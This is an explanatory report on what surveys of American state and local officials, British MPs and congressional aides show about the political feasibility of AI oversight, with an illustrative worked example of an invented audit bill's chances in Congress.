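# What surveys of legislators and officials reveal about the political feasibility of AI oversight

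## What political feasibility means and how surveys try to measure it

AI oversight means the rules and public bodies that check, limit or require disclosure about how artificial intelligence systems are built and used. Since about 2021, researchers, polling firms and advocacy groups have asked legislators, their aides, local officials and the general public what they fear from AI, whom they would trust to regulate it and which rules they would support. Outside academia, the answers matter mainly as evidence about political feasibility, which is the chance that the institutions that must agree to a measure will adopt it and keep it in force.

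For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked 504 elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships in mid-2023 whether they agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government", and about 74% did. This doesn't show that a law was close, because the statement named no rule, no regulator and nobody who would bear the cost, and none of the 504 had a vote in Congress. More than three years later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

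### Defining political feasibility

In *On the notion of political feasibility*, Majone (1975) complained that analysts can point to a definite constraint when they explain why a policy is technically or economically infeasible, but call policies politically infeasible without naming one. On Majone's account, a proposal is feasible if it satisfies all the relevant constraints, and anyone who calls it infeasible should be ready to name the one it fails. The political constraints fall into three groups: the available political resources, the permissible distribution of a policy's benefits and costs, and the institutional framework. Majone also warned against confusing feasibility with political cost, since a bill may pass even if voting for it loses a senator the next election.

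Other definitions are broader. Skodvin (2007), in *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy*, quotes the political scientist Webber's 1985 definition of a feasible policy as one that governments could adopt and implement so that it solves or eases the problem. Under that definition, a law that passes easily but achieves nothing is infeasible. The narrower definition covers only adoption and survival, and leaves out effectiveness because opinion surveys don't measure it. Philosophers have refined the concept in two ways. *How do we define the feasible set?* treats feasibility as a matter of degree, so it makes sense to speak of a policy's chances. *Political Feasibility*, a conceptual study, ties feasibility to particular agents pursuing particular actions and outcomes. For example, an audit requirement for AI companies may have good prospects in California's legislature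 but poor ones in Congress at the same time.

Skodvin argues that because the groups a rule would bind have no votes in the bodies that adopt it, feasibility depends on whether supporters can assemble a winning coalition among those who do vote. An industry can prevent this only if some decision-makers represent its interests and their votes can change the result. When Norway taxed carbon dioxide, for example, energy-intensive industry on the mainland won an exemption, while offshore petroleum, which mattered far more to the economy, had to accept a rising burden. Skodvin also draws on an argument by the economists Buchanan and Tullock that a small, intensely interested group can outweigh a large majority whose members each gain a little. AI oversight roughly fits this pattern, since a few companies would pay most of the cost and the public would share the benefit.

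### One invented bill, step by step

Suppose a member of the House introduces a bill that would require developers of the largest AI models to hire outside auditors before each release, and would fine those that don't. Suppose also that an anonymous survey has found that 70% of House members favor outside audits. The numbers below are made up; the first two are shares of members, and the rest are the bill's chances of reaching each stage.

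| Step | What happens to the bill | What is left | Can a survey observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Members agree with audits in principle | 70% of members | Yes |
| Priority | Members would spend time and favors on the issue | 30% of members | Yes, if respondents must rank issues |
| Vote | Leaders schedule it in both chambers | 25% chance | No |
| Majority | Both chambers pass the same text (60% likely, given a vote) | 15% chance | In part, through stated voting intentions |
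| Veto | The president signs, or Congress overrides (70% likely, given passage) | 10.5% chance | No |
| Survival | The law is still in force five years later (80% likely, given enactment) | 8.4% chance | No |

Each probability in the last four rows assumes that the previous step has succeeded, so the chance that all four steps succeed is 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.084. A measure with 70 percent support in the survey therefore has about a one in twelve chance, even though the respondents answered honestly.

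Legislators' stated views are the easiest part of political feasibility to measure and also the easiest to misread. Suppose 70% of House members tell a survey that they support AI audits. That is about 305 of 435 members, far more than the 218 needed for a majority when everyone votes. But a bill that adds fines to the audits may have less support. If 55% of members would back the actual text, the bill has about 239 supporters and fails if it loses 22 of them.

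A person's position on an issue is separate from its salience, which is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. A legislator can sincerely favor audits but never raise the subject with a committee chair because taxes, health care and the next election take up their time. A questionnaire about AI alone cannot detect this because it has no questions comparing AI with other issues.

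Most bills stop before a vote. According to LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, members introduced 19,315 measures in the Congress of 2023–24, and 275 of them (1.4%) reached completion. Bills pass a single chamber more often. Brookings (2024), a Washington research institute, counted 5,428 bills and joint resolutions introduced in the Senate in 2021–22, of which 490 passed, or about 9%. These rates understate the prospects of a serious bill, because members also introduce measures to make a point or please constituents, so the invented bill's 25% chance of a vote is not absurd. That chance depends on very few people. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their joint AI bill. If the leaders of both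 chambers promised the invented bill a vote, its overall chance would rise from 8% to about 34%, even if no member changed their opinion. Elections can have a similar effect, since a new majority brings new leaders, and Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

Knowing exactly what every member wants would not be enough to predict a vote. Skodvin retells a textbook example in which 55 people with known, fixed rankings choose among five options. Choosing the option with the most first places, holding a runoff between the leaders, using a points system, and running a series of head-to-head contests each produce a different winner. Legislators also act strategically by reordering votes, adding or withdrawing alternatives, and trading support on one issue for support on another. Trading can help a bill as well as hurt it. A measure that few members care about can become law inside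 a large package that most of them want, so a low survey figure does not prove that it is infeasible.

The next obstacle is the veto player, which the political scientist George Tsebelis defined in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. For a federal law in the United States, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president, unless two thirds of each chamber override the president's veto. In the invented case, the 305 members who like audits in principle would exceed the 290 needed for an override in a full House, but the 239 who back the text would not. After enactment, courts can strike a law down, a later Congress can repeal or postpone it, and an agency without money can leave it unenforced. Researchers can repeat a survey to learn whether support lasts, but they cannot survey the judges who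 will sit on a future court.

### Who decides on AI oversight

In the United States, several levels of government share power over AI. Congress makes federal law, but Senate rules let 41 of the 100 senators block a final vote on most bills. The president can direct federal agencies without Congress. For example, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to act on the secure deployment of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. A later president can revoke such an order. States pass their own laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes those that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for frontier models. Congress could override state laws through preemption, a federal measure that stops states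 from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that none of the three main frontier bills before Congress in early December 2026 would override stronger state laws. Cities and counties mostly govern their own use of AI, but their choices can influence state law. Hatz and colleagues give the example of Seattle, whose guidelines influenced law in Washington state.

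In the United Kingdom, decisions about AI oversight rest mainly with the government, meaning the prime minister and other ministers. The government drafts most of the bills that become law and largely controls the timetable of the elected House of Commons, where it normally has a majority. The unelected House of Lords can amend bills and delay most of them for about a year. Ministers can also act without a new law, by leaving AI to existing regulators or issuing guidance. A survey of ordinary members of Parliament is therefore better evidence of the limits ministers work within than of what they will propose.

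In the European Union, the Commission, the executive body, proposes nearly all laws. The Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states sit, must then agree on a text. The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 states that together hold 65% of the Union's population. Skodvin notes that such demanding rules give minorities something close to a veto and favor the status quo. The EU still adopted its AI Act, which the Parliament approved in 2024. A survey of only members of the Parliament leaves out the governments in the Council, and a large enough group of them can stop a proposal.

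### The vocabulary of surveys

An elite survey questions people who hold public office or work directly for those who do, such as legislators, their aides or local officials. A public poll covers the general adult population or voters. Either kind can use a random sample, in which researchers choose whom to invite by chance, so eager or well-connected people are no more likely to be invited than others. Hatz and colleagues used random samples of elected officials that the nonprofit CivicPulse drew from localities with more than 1,000 residents.

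The margin of error is how far a random sample's result is likely to differ, by chance, from the result of surveying everyone. For 504 respondents, it is roughly four percentage points in either direction. It does not account for badly worded questions or for nonresponse bias, which occurs when people who answer have different views from people who don't. Careful studies therefore also report a response rate, the share of invited people who answered. Nonresponse bias is a practical concern in surveys of busy officials, because an office that already cares about AI has more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it.

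Respondents who say they support AI oversight may also mean either hard or soft governance. Hard governance means binding rules with formal enforcement, while soft governance means lighter oversight, such as notices and standards. The invented audit bill is hard governance. An example of soft governance is the White House pact on frontier AI that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in September 2026. The pact includes independent audits, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called the result a self-regulatory framework. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A legislator who tells a pollster that AI companies need outside audits might be content with the pact or might want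 the bill, and the 70% figure does not separate the two.

A dispute can be entirely about whether oversight is voluntary or mandatory. Two weeks before the pact, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied organizations wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits under government standards. The distinction is also less clear in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's framework for new models, which had not been published by mid-October, as a de facto licensing system. Such an arrangement may bind companies tightly without any vote in Congress, so it can be feasible when a statute with the same content is not.

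### What kinds of evidence exist

Anonymous surveys of officials and their staff come closest to measuring what they think, and a few also measure how much priority they give an issue. Anonymity lets respondents depart from their party's position, but it also makes it easy to agree with a proposal, since nobody can hold them to the answer. Statements on the record, such as speeches, committee questions and bill sponsorship, carry more risk because voters, donors and party leaders can see them. That audience also gives politicians a reason to say what it wants to hear. Public polls measure the opinions of the people officials depend on for reelection, so they bear on lawmaking indirectly.

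In survey experiments, researchers randomly vary a message or a feature of a policy to test whether it changes people's answers. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects support, for example whether fines reduce support for an audit rule more than a new regulator does. This can show how support for audits in general differs from support for a particular audit bill, although the choices remain hypothetical.

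Researchers can check the steps from the scheduling of a vote onward by comparing earlier survey answers with what governments then did. Political scientists use the word "congruence" for agreement between the policy a majority says it wants and the policy in force. AI laws are few and recent, so most cases with a known outcome come from climate and biotechnology policy, where pollsters were asking similar questions decades earlier.

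## Surveys of American state and local officials

Most of the evidence on how American state and local officials view rules for AI comes from two research projects. Hatz and colleagues, working with CivicPulse, surveyed 524 local elected officials in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The second project surveyed state legislators. The 129 offices that took part answered between December 2021 and early 2022, but Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff did not publish the results until January 2026, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*.

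Both datasets therefore predate 2024 and are old for this subject. The state legislators replied months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the later group of local officials replied before any state had passed a law on frontier models. Researchers have questioned state and local officials since then, but either in small numbers or mainly about the AI tools that officials use themselves.

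### An earlier survey about adoption

Before either project, Horowitz and Kahn asked 690 local officials which uses of AI they would accept, and published the results in 2021. The officials supported self-driving vehicles more than surgery by autonomous machines, and support for the vehicles was especially strong among those who had used ride-hailing apps before the pandemic. Jacobson and colleagues cite the study as also finding that officials of both parties supported using AI to plan for natural disasters.

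Horowitz and Kahn studied officials for two reasons. Officials make many of the decisions about when and how to allow AI, and ordinary citizens, who can't follow every issue, take cues from them. If citizens do take these cues, early agreement among officials affects public opinion as well as legislation, because voters who hear much the same thing from both parties have no partisan signal to follow. A split among officials would also spread to the public.

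### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

ChatGPT happened to come out between the two CivicPulse waves, so Hatz and colleagues could compare officials' views from before and after AI became a regular subject of news and conversation.

About 83% of the officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, and 69% expected more misinformation. They also expected more political polarization, along with gains in innovation and infrastructure. An official who expects more surveillance doesn't necessarily object to it; a county commissioner might want more cameras downtown, for example.

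The share of officials who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, narrowing their gap with the whole sample from 13 points to six.

Chance is unlikely to explain changes of that size. With about 500 people in each wave, random variation could produce a difference of up to about six points between the two overall figures, but the actual difference was 18. The margin is wider for Republicans because there were fewer of them. But even if only 200 had answered each time, chance would explain a change of nine or ten points at most, and the actual change was 25.

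ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the change, but comparing two dates cannot separate its effect from that of other events in those twelve months, including the open letters and congressional hearings of spring 2023. There was also no comparison group of officials who had missed the news about AI. The surveys do show that Republican officials' views on the general question were not yet fixed. A share that rose by 25 points in a year could presumably fall again if party leaders or donors took a clear line against regulation.

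Many of the officials also said that they felt underprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. People with little information can answer a questionnaire sincerely, but they have less reason to stick to their answers once they see a bill, a cost estimate or a letter from the local chamber of commerce.

Hatz and colleagues also found majority support for policies on data privacy, unemployment caused by AI, and the safety and fairness of AI systems. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and more consistently across policies. So by 2023 the parties were close on whether government should regulate AI, but further apart on what it should do. The survey of state legislators examined the second question in more detail.

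### Who answered the survey of state legislators

In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed all 7,355 state legislators on their list, following up an earlier email experiment by two of the three researchers. They received 129 replies, just under 2%, so nonresponse bias could be large. Staff could answer for the office, so some replies may reflect an aide's opinion rather than the legislator's.

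Replies came from 44 states, with none from California, Delaware, Indiana, Nevada, New Jersey or Texas. California is the most serious gap because its legislature has since enacted one of the few state laws on frontier models.

The sample resembled state legislators as a whole on most traits the authors could check. Women made up 32% of the sample, compared with 31% of all legislators, and members of lower chambers made up 71%, compared with 73%. Average time in office was about five and a half years, compared with six. But the sample overrepresented Republicans, who made up 65% of it and 54% of all legislators, and underrepresented Democrats, who made up 33% and 45%. The survey's overall percentages therefore lean toward Republican opinion, and the figures for each party are safer to use.

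Those party figures come from only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, though, judging by the shares, and some respondents skipped questions. With groups this small, a gap between the parties has to reach roughly 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. When Jacobson and colleagues find no significant difference between the parties on a question, a real gap of 10 or 15 points could still exist.

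The questionnaire's definition of AI is also dated. It described computer systems that do tasks usually requiring human intelligence, such as identifying people in photos, diagnosing skin cancer, blocking spam, helping to run factories and predicting what a shopper will buy. It then mentioned self-driving vehicles, facial recognition, social media algorithms and industrial robots. It did not mention chatbots or systems that write text or code. A legislator who favored regulating "AI" in early 2022 was probably thinking of facial recognition or social media feeds.

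### Shared concern and divided remedies

On broad questions the legislators mostly agreed. When Jacobson and colleagues offered a choice between starting to regulate now and waiting until people know more, 65% wanted to start now, with no significant difference between the parties. 73% chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern over the view that its benefits are tremendous and the risks manageable. 96% supported the careful management of AI, but this is weak evidence of support for oversight, because a legislator who wants companies to manage AI entirely by themselves could also agree with that statement.

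Respondents split by party when asked what government should do. They could choose hard governance, described as formal regulation; soft governance, described as government monitoring, oversight and incentives; or self-regulation by companies with little government oversight.

| View of state legislators, 2021–22 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
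| Would support a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Government should oversee AI but not regulate it formally | 33% | 53% |

Another 8% of Republicans chose industry self-regulation. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is well beyond what chance would produce in samples of this size, although the true gap could be from about 12 to 46 points.

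The article reports answers on formal regulation only by party, but those figures suggest that about 48% of the sample favored it, or about 51% after adjusting the party shares to match the actual makeup of state legislatures. As many as 65% wanted to start regulating, but that figure substantially overstates support for binding law. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in six respondents chose "regulate now" and then chose something short of formal regulation.

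Support for specific laws was lower still. In early 2022, Jacobson and colleagues listed ten kinds of legislation and let respondents select any that they would support or like to see introduced in their state. Privacy was the only item that a majority selected, at 64%. A requirement that companies perform risk assessments for certain AI products came second at 45%, with no significant difference between the parties. It was the item most similar to the invented audit bill in the previous section. The other items included laws on facial recognition, deepfakes, social media content and the use of algorithms in hiring or college admissions.

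These figures measure something weaker than votes. An empty box can mean opposition, indifference, or a busy aide rushing through a survey meant to take three to five minutes. If a bill on risk assessments had come to the floor, many respondents who left the box empty might have voted for it, and many who ticked the box might have objected to the text.

The widest reported partisan gap on any type of legislation was over a law to increase government capacity and expertise in AI, which Republicans were 31 points less likely than Democrats to support. Republicans were also much less likely to support a law encouraging skilled scientists and engineers to immigrate, but the parties supported public funding for AI research at similar rates.

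The 31-point gap may matter more for AI oversight than its place on a long list suggests. Almost any binding rule needs people in government who can judge the quality of a risk assessment. A legislature could require assessments with votes from both parties and then split over paying for anyone to check them, which would leave the law in force but with little effect.

### Risks that divide the parties

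Legislators' agreement about risk was also limited. Jacobson and colleagues gave them short descriptions of five uses of AI, each with an argument on either side, and asked whether the risks of each use outweigh the benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats who said risks outweigh benefits | Republicans who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending products, news and social media content | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
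| Automating labor | 30% | 18% |
| Predicting crime for the police | 51% | 18% |
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The parties gave nearly the same answers about recommendations and self-driving cars but were more than 30 points apart on policing and weapons. The gap on labor automation fell in between and was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The table shows that the two parties agreed about AI's risks in general and in consumer products but disagreed about the risks of its use by the police and the military, so their disagreements were not limited to remedies. Policing and the military had divided the parties long before AI. The wording of the questions probably contributed too. The item on policing mentioned that civil rights groups and some researchers say such systems increase arrests in minority neighborhoods, which would have reminded legislators of an existing partisan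 dispute.

Republican respondents were fairly comfortable with government using AI but much less comfortable with government regulating it. Only 18% of them thought the risks of predictive policing outweigh the benefits, and most did not endorse formal regulation of AI. Democrats leaned the other way on both questions. A bill that limits how government agencies use AI therefore faces a different political problem from one that limits companies, even if the two are worded similarly.

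These answers also do not measure support for rules. Two of the question's four options called for careful management or regulation, one for people who thought the risks were greater and one for people who thought the benefits were. A legislator could rate self-driving cars a net benefit and still want the state to license them.

Jacobson and colleagues checked the overall pattern with principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scales that account for most of the variation in people's answers. They used 12 questions and the 91 respondents who answered all of them. The first scale ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern for ethics, regulation and careful management. It accounted for about 54% of the variation and had little to do with party. The second scale accounted for 21% and was related to both party and a preference for listening to the public.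 In early 2022, party therefore predicted legislators' general outlook on AI less well than one might expect from American politics at the time.

One of the 12 questions measured salience, which few AI surveys do, by asking how much priority AI should have compared with topics such as health care, education, immigration and the environment. The paper uses the answers only in its statistical analysis and gives no percentages for them, so it does not show how many of the 65% who wanted regulation now would have put it ahead of any other topic.

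The local surveys are reasonably consistent with this. In spring 2022, a few months after the legislators replied, 43% of Republican local officials agreed that government should regulate AI, close to the 38% of Republican legislators who wanted formal regulation. By mid-2023 the local figure was 68%. Republican legislators may also have become more supportive, but Jacobson and colleagues surveyed them only once. The statement put to local officials did not distinguish formal from informal regulation, so some of the new Republican support could be for informal regulation.

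Drawing on the survey and on four case studies of AI legislation in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the early agreement on light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a notice requirement because it costs businesses little and implies that the state approves of the technology. Democrats may accept the same requirement because they expect nothing stronger to pass, or because they see it as a first step toward tougher rules. Both would say in a survey that they support the measure, but they would disagree about whether to go further.

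### Whom legislators would listen to

Legislators rarely write technical rules without outside advice, so it matters whose advice they trust. Jacobson and colleagues asked respondents to rank seven groups by how important it is for policymakers to listen to them on AI: advocacy organizations, the public, private companies, international bodies, the federal government, academics and think tanks, and the media.

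Republicans and Democrats differed most on private companies. Republicans ranked them a standard deviation higher, which is a large gap by the conventions of survey research. Republicans also gave more weight to the public, while Democrats gave more to international bodies and academics. Democrats gave somewhat more weight to the federal government too, but that difference could be due to chance.

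Democrats and Republicans came closest to agreeing on academics. On AI policy in general, Democrats on average ranked them second and Republicans third. Both parties ranked them second on ethical and social questions, and third on national security and economic competitiveness. This gives researchers a better chance of being heard than companies or advocacy groups have, though officials who listen to them may not follow their advice. The rankings also come from a period when few academics were testifying about AI and few companies had organized lobbying on it in state capitals.

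The ranking also suggests how the agreement on risks might break down in practice. Suppose a committee considers a risk-assessment bill that 45% of members of each party like in principle. If AI companies testify that the bill would be costly, their testimony should influence Republicans more than Democrats, and support could split along party lines without anyone changing their mind about the risks.

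### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys mostly cover how officials use AI, with little on how they would regulate it. CivicPulse surveyed 1,399 local officials, including members of city councils, county commissions and school boards, in September and October 2025. Its *Polarization in America* (2026) reports that most of them valued simple digital tools for engaging residents: 80% saw value in online calendars, 75% in recordings of board meetings and 74% in livestreams. They agreed less about the value of complex tools, including AI. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, described officials' interest in using such tools as significantly lower.

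Low interest in an AI tool for a town website is weak evidence about officials' views on AI oversight, since an official might be cautious about the technology or might run a small office with no money for it. The result does suggest that local governments were not rushing to adopt AI by late 2025.

Croce and Siddiki's *What Municipalities Really Want* surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many from rural towns and villages, and concluded that many municipal governments were already using consumer AI tools. MissionSquare Research Institute and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,000 state and local employees in January 2025, and ICMA, an association of city and county managers, reported that nearly half already used AI at work. Their attitudes toward AI varied widely. Most of these employees are not elected officials and do not vote on AI laws, though some will have to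 carry them out.

Officials' growing use of AI tools could affect their opinions on regulation, but the direction isn't clear. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, officials who had used ride-hailing apps were more favorable to self-driving vehicles, so familiarity with one technology may make people more comfortable with a related one. But officials who use AI tools daily also see their mistakes. None of these surveys followed the same officials over time to find out which effect is stronger.

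*Michigan Public Policy Survey suggests uncertainty among local officials* (The Michigan Daily, 2025) covered an April 2025 report from the University of Michigan's statewide survey of local government leaders, which began in 2009. According to the report's title, the leaders described significant increases in police surveillance technology and uncertainty about introducing AI. Predictive policing had been one of the two most divisive uses of AI among state legislators three years earlier, so this uncertainty suggests that many local leaders had not yet taken partisan positions.

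The most direct recent evidence on regulation comes from Ohio, where the statehouse news service Gongwer and the communications firm Werth run a recurring anonymous poll of state legislators. On March 2, 2026, they asked six questions about AI. Forty members replied, about 30% of the legislature's 132 seats, compared with 2% in the national survey. The rate was probably higher in Ohio because legislators know the poll and its sponsors. A later edition on the midterm elections drew replies from 35%, according to the Marietta Times' *Survey of Ohio lawmakers reveals predictions for 2026 midterms* (2026).

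Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, which gave survey results by party, reported that most respondents used AI in their legislative work and thought it made them more efficient. Only 10% saw AI primarily as a cause of job losses, and 3%, a single legislator, thought people should avoid it. 38% were undecided on whether government should use more AI, and 39% on whether students should use it for schoolwork.

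| Who should regulate AI? (Ohio legislators, March 2026) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 73% | 28% |
| State government | 7% | 40% |
| Nobody | 0% | 8% |
| Undecided | 20% | 24% |

The percentages are less precise than they look. They are consistent with a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which 73% of Democrats is 11 people, 8% of Republicans is two, and each Republican accounts for four percentage points. The 45-point difference between the parties on federal regulation is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference among Republicans between state regulation (ten people) and federal regulation (seven) could be.

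Of the 40 Ohio legislators surveyed in 2026, 29 wanted either the federal or the state government to regulate AI, nine were undecided and two wanted no regulation. Like the earlier respondents, most accepted that some government should regulate AI, but the parties disagreed about how. In 2021–22 the disagreement was about hard and soft governance and the size of government, while in Ohio it was about which government should act.

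The Democratic answers are consistent with the national survey, in which Democrats were more inclined than Republicans to look to the federal government for guidance on AI. The Republican answers are less encouraging for those who want Congress to replace state rules with a single national standard, because more Republicans in this small group chose the states than chose Washington. Legislators who chose "federal" did not necessarily support preemption either, since a federal law can leave stricter state rules in place and the poll did not offer "both" as an answer.

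## Surveys of national legislators and their staff

National legislatures are small, and few of their members have time for questionnaires. The clearest poll of sitting national legislators about AI comes from Britain. In the United States, pollsters mostly question congressional aides rather than members of Congress. In the European Union, the evidence comes from hearings and a small expert panel.

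### British MPs in 2023

In May 2023 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 108 of the 650 members of Parliament online for Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy and advocacy. Appraise's *What do MPs think of AI?* (2023) describes the sample as representative of the House of Commons at the time. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about nine points for a result near 50%.

Shortly before the survey, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced that it would leave AI to existing regulators. According to UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds*, only 6% of respondents (six or seven people) believed that those regulators had the necessary skills or expertise. Conservatives were barely more confident than Labour MPs, at 7% and 6%. Sampling error could move the overall figure by a few points, but it is very unlikely that as many as one in seven of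 all MPs held this belief.

The government kept to its plan anyway. An MP can doubt the regulators and still prefer them to a new agency, and Conservative MPs had little reason to defy their leaders over a subject that few voters raised. The result also does not show what the doubters wanted, which could have been bigger budgets for the regulators, a new law or less regulation.

Only 23% of the MPs felt they understood AI's implications for citizens and society. At least seven in ten respondents therefore neither felt they understood those implications nor expressed confidence in the regulators.

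Among the MPs, 44% were more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, 27% were more pessimistic and 29% were unsure. But only 9% expected its effects to be fairly distributed across society, and 63% did not. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reported how comfortable they were with particular uses. In three rows of the table, one figure is 100% minus the two that Carter reported.

| Use of AI | Comfortable | Uncomfortable | Neither, or don't know |
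|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering emails for spam or fraud | 57% | 17% | 26% |
| Deciding credit scores and insurance premiums | 31% | 46% | 23% |
| Moderating harmful content | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| Spread of AI-generated content | 10% | 67% | 23% |

A majority of MPs were comfortable only with spam filtering, which they had used for years. They objected most to AI-generated content, perhaps partly because it was new to most people in early 2023. Between 23% and 32% of MPs took no side on each use, so ministers and party whips could have tried to persuade many uncommitted MPs on a bill about credit scoring or content moderation.

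The July 2024 election gave Labour a large majority and replaced about half of the House. The May 2023 poll still appears to be the latest published survey of MPs about AI, so polling cannot show how the new House's views differ from the old one's. Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025) reported that by December 2025 the technology minister had effectively dismissed an overarching AI bill for the foreseeable future. This retreat does not show whether Labour's backbench MPs were keen on a bill or indifferent to it.

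### Why aides' views matter

Congressional aides read the mail, meet lobbyists, draft bills and advise members how to vote. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, while committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980. The research and audit agencies that serve Congress have lost 45% of their in-house expertise since the mid-1970s. Noveck also pointed to the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws. This gives Congress more reason to settle technical details itself, and aides write most of them.

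Few of them have a technical background. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher who sees a shortage of technical talent, "especially on the right". An office without its own expert has to rely more on outsiders, including AI companies, to explain what a proposed audit or test would involve.

Aides are also young and leave quickly. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) puts their number at about 12,000 and their average age at 27. Undated figures from Claremont McKenna College give an average tenure of 3.1 years, with 43% planning to leave before the Congress they were working in ended. A survey of aides can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes their mind, because many respondents will have left before a bill reaches a vote.

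An aide's honest opinion can differ from the member's vote. Aides don't face voters or donors, they can misjudge what constituents want, and they draft what the member asks for even when they disagree. Party leaders can also make a vote a test of loyalty.

For example, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025), a review of a recurring survey of senior aides, includes an April question about President Trump's new tariffs. Among Republican aides, 42% said their member opposed the tariffs and 42% said their member supported them. On April 30 the Senate voted on a resolution to end the emergency declaration behind the global tariffs, and only three of its 53 Republicans voted for it. The survey covered both chambers, and a senator could oppose the tariffs without wanting to overrule the president. But a forecast based on the aides' answers would have predicted many more Republican votes for the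 resolution.

### What congressional aides want

CNCT's Capitol Pulse surveys ask aides for their own opinions, and HillFaith, a Christian ministry to congressional staff, publishes many of the results. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86% of responding aides said government, rather than private industry, was the first place to look for AI regulation. By party, the figure was 96% among Democratic aides and 77% among Republican aides. By chamber, it was 93% in the Senate and 84% in the House.

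HillFaith does not report the survey's sample size, dates or response rate, or how Capitol Pulse chose the aides, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error or judge nonresponse bias.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. HillFaith reports 88% for aides over 30 and 94% for younger aides, so the overall share should normally be at least 88%, not 86%. The 86% is probably the midpoint between the two parties' figures, as HillFaith describes it. In that case, at least 88% of all respondents chose government, and Democrats made up roughly 58% or more of the sample. The main finding would still hold, since more than three quarters of the aides in each party chose government.

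That finding is still weak evidence of support for binding law, because a choice between government and industry doesn't separate hard from soft governance.

A later Capitol Pulse survey, which the Institute for Family Studies described in February 2026, dealt with the division of power between Washington and the states. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reported these answers, again without a sample size, dates or method:

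| Preferred source of AI rules | Share of aides |
|---|---|
| A "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules | 57% |
| Federal rules only | 37% |
| State rules only | 3% |
| Presidential executive orders | 3% |

The White House was pressing for preemption at the time, yet 57.5% of Republican aides preferred the combination, almost the same as the 57% of Democratic aides. Some of the partisan gap in the Ohio poll may therefore have come from forcing legislators to pick one level of government, although the two surveys covered different groups, congressional aides and state legislators.

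The aides' support for a combination is weak evidence of how their employers would vote on preemption. If Capitol Pulse used the word "reasonable" in the question, it probably raised support, since few people object to anything described that way. Aides could also have understood "a combination" in different ways. One might picture federal minimum standards that states can exceed, and another a federal law that overrides state rules on frontier models but leaves deepfakes to the states. Both would count toward the 57%, but the legislators they work for could end up on opposite sides of a preemption bill.

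Support for regulation did not extend to government ownership. In another Capitol Pulse survey, reported in HillFaith's *Dem Aides Lead Opposition to Govt. AI Equity Stakes*, 63% of aides opposed government stakes in AI companies. Among Democratic aides, 67% were strongly opposed, compared with 30% of Republican aides.

### What aides expect Congress to pass

Punchbowl News, a Washington news outlet, and the firm LSG run the Canvass, a recurring survey of more senior aides, mostly chiefs of staff, communications directors and legislative directors. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), 49% of respondents had worked in Congress for at least ten years. Most are older and more senior than the average aide, and many would be present when a member decides how to vote.

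The Canvass also includes questions about what the member wants and what Congress will do, which makes it more useful for judging feasibility. In an early edition, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2023), 63% of aides (71% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans) said it was important to their member for that Congress to prioritize legislation on AI risks. But only 13% thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year.

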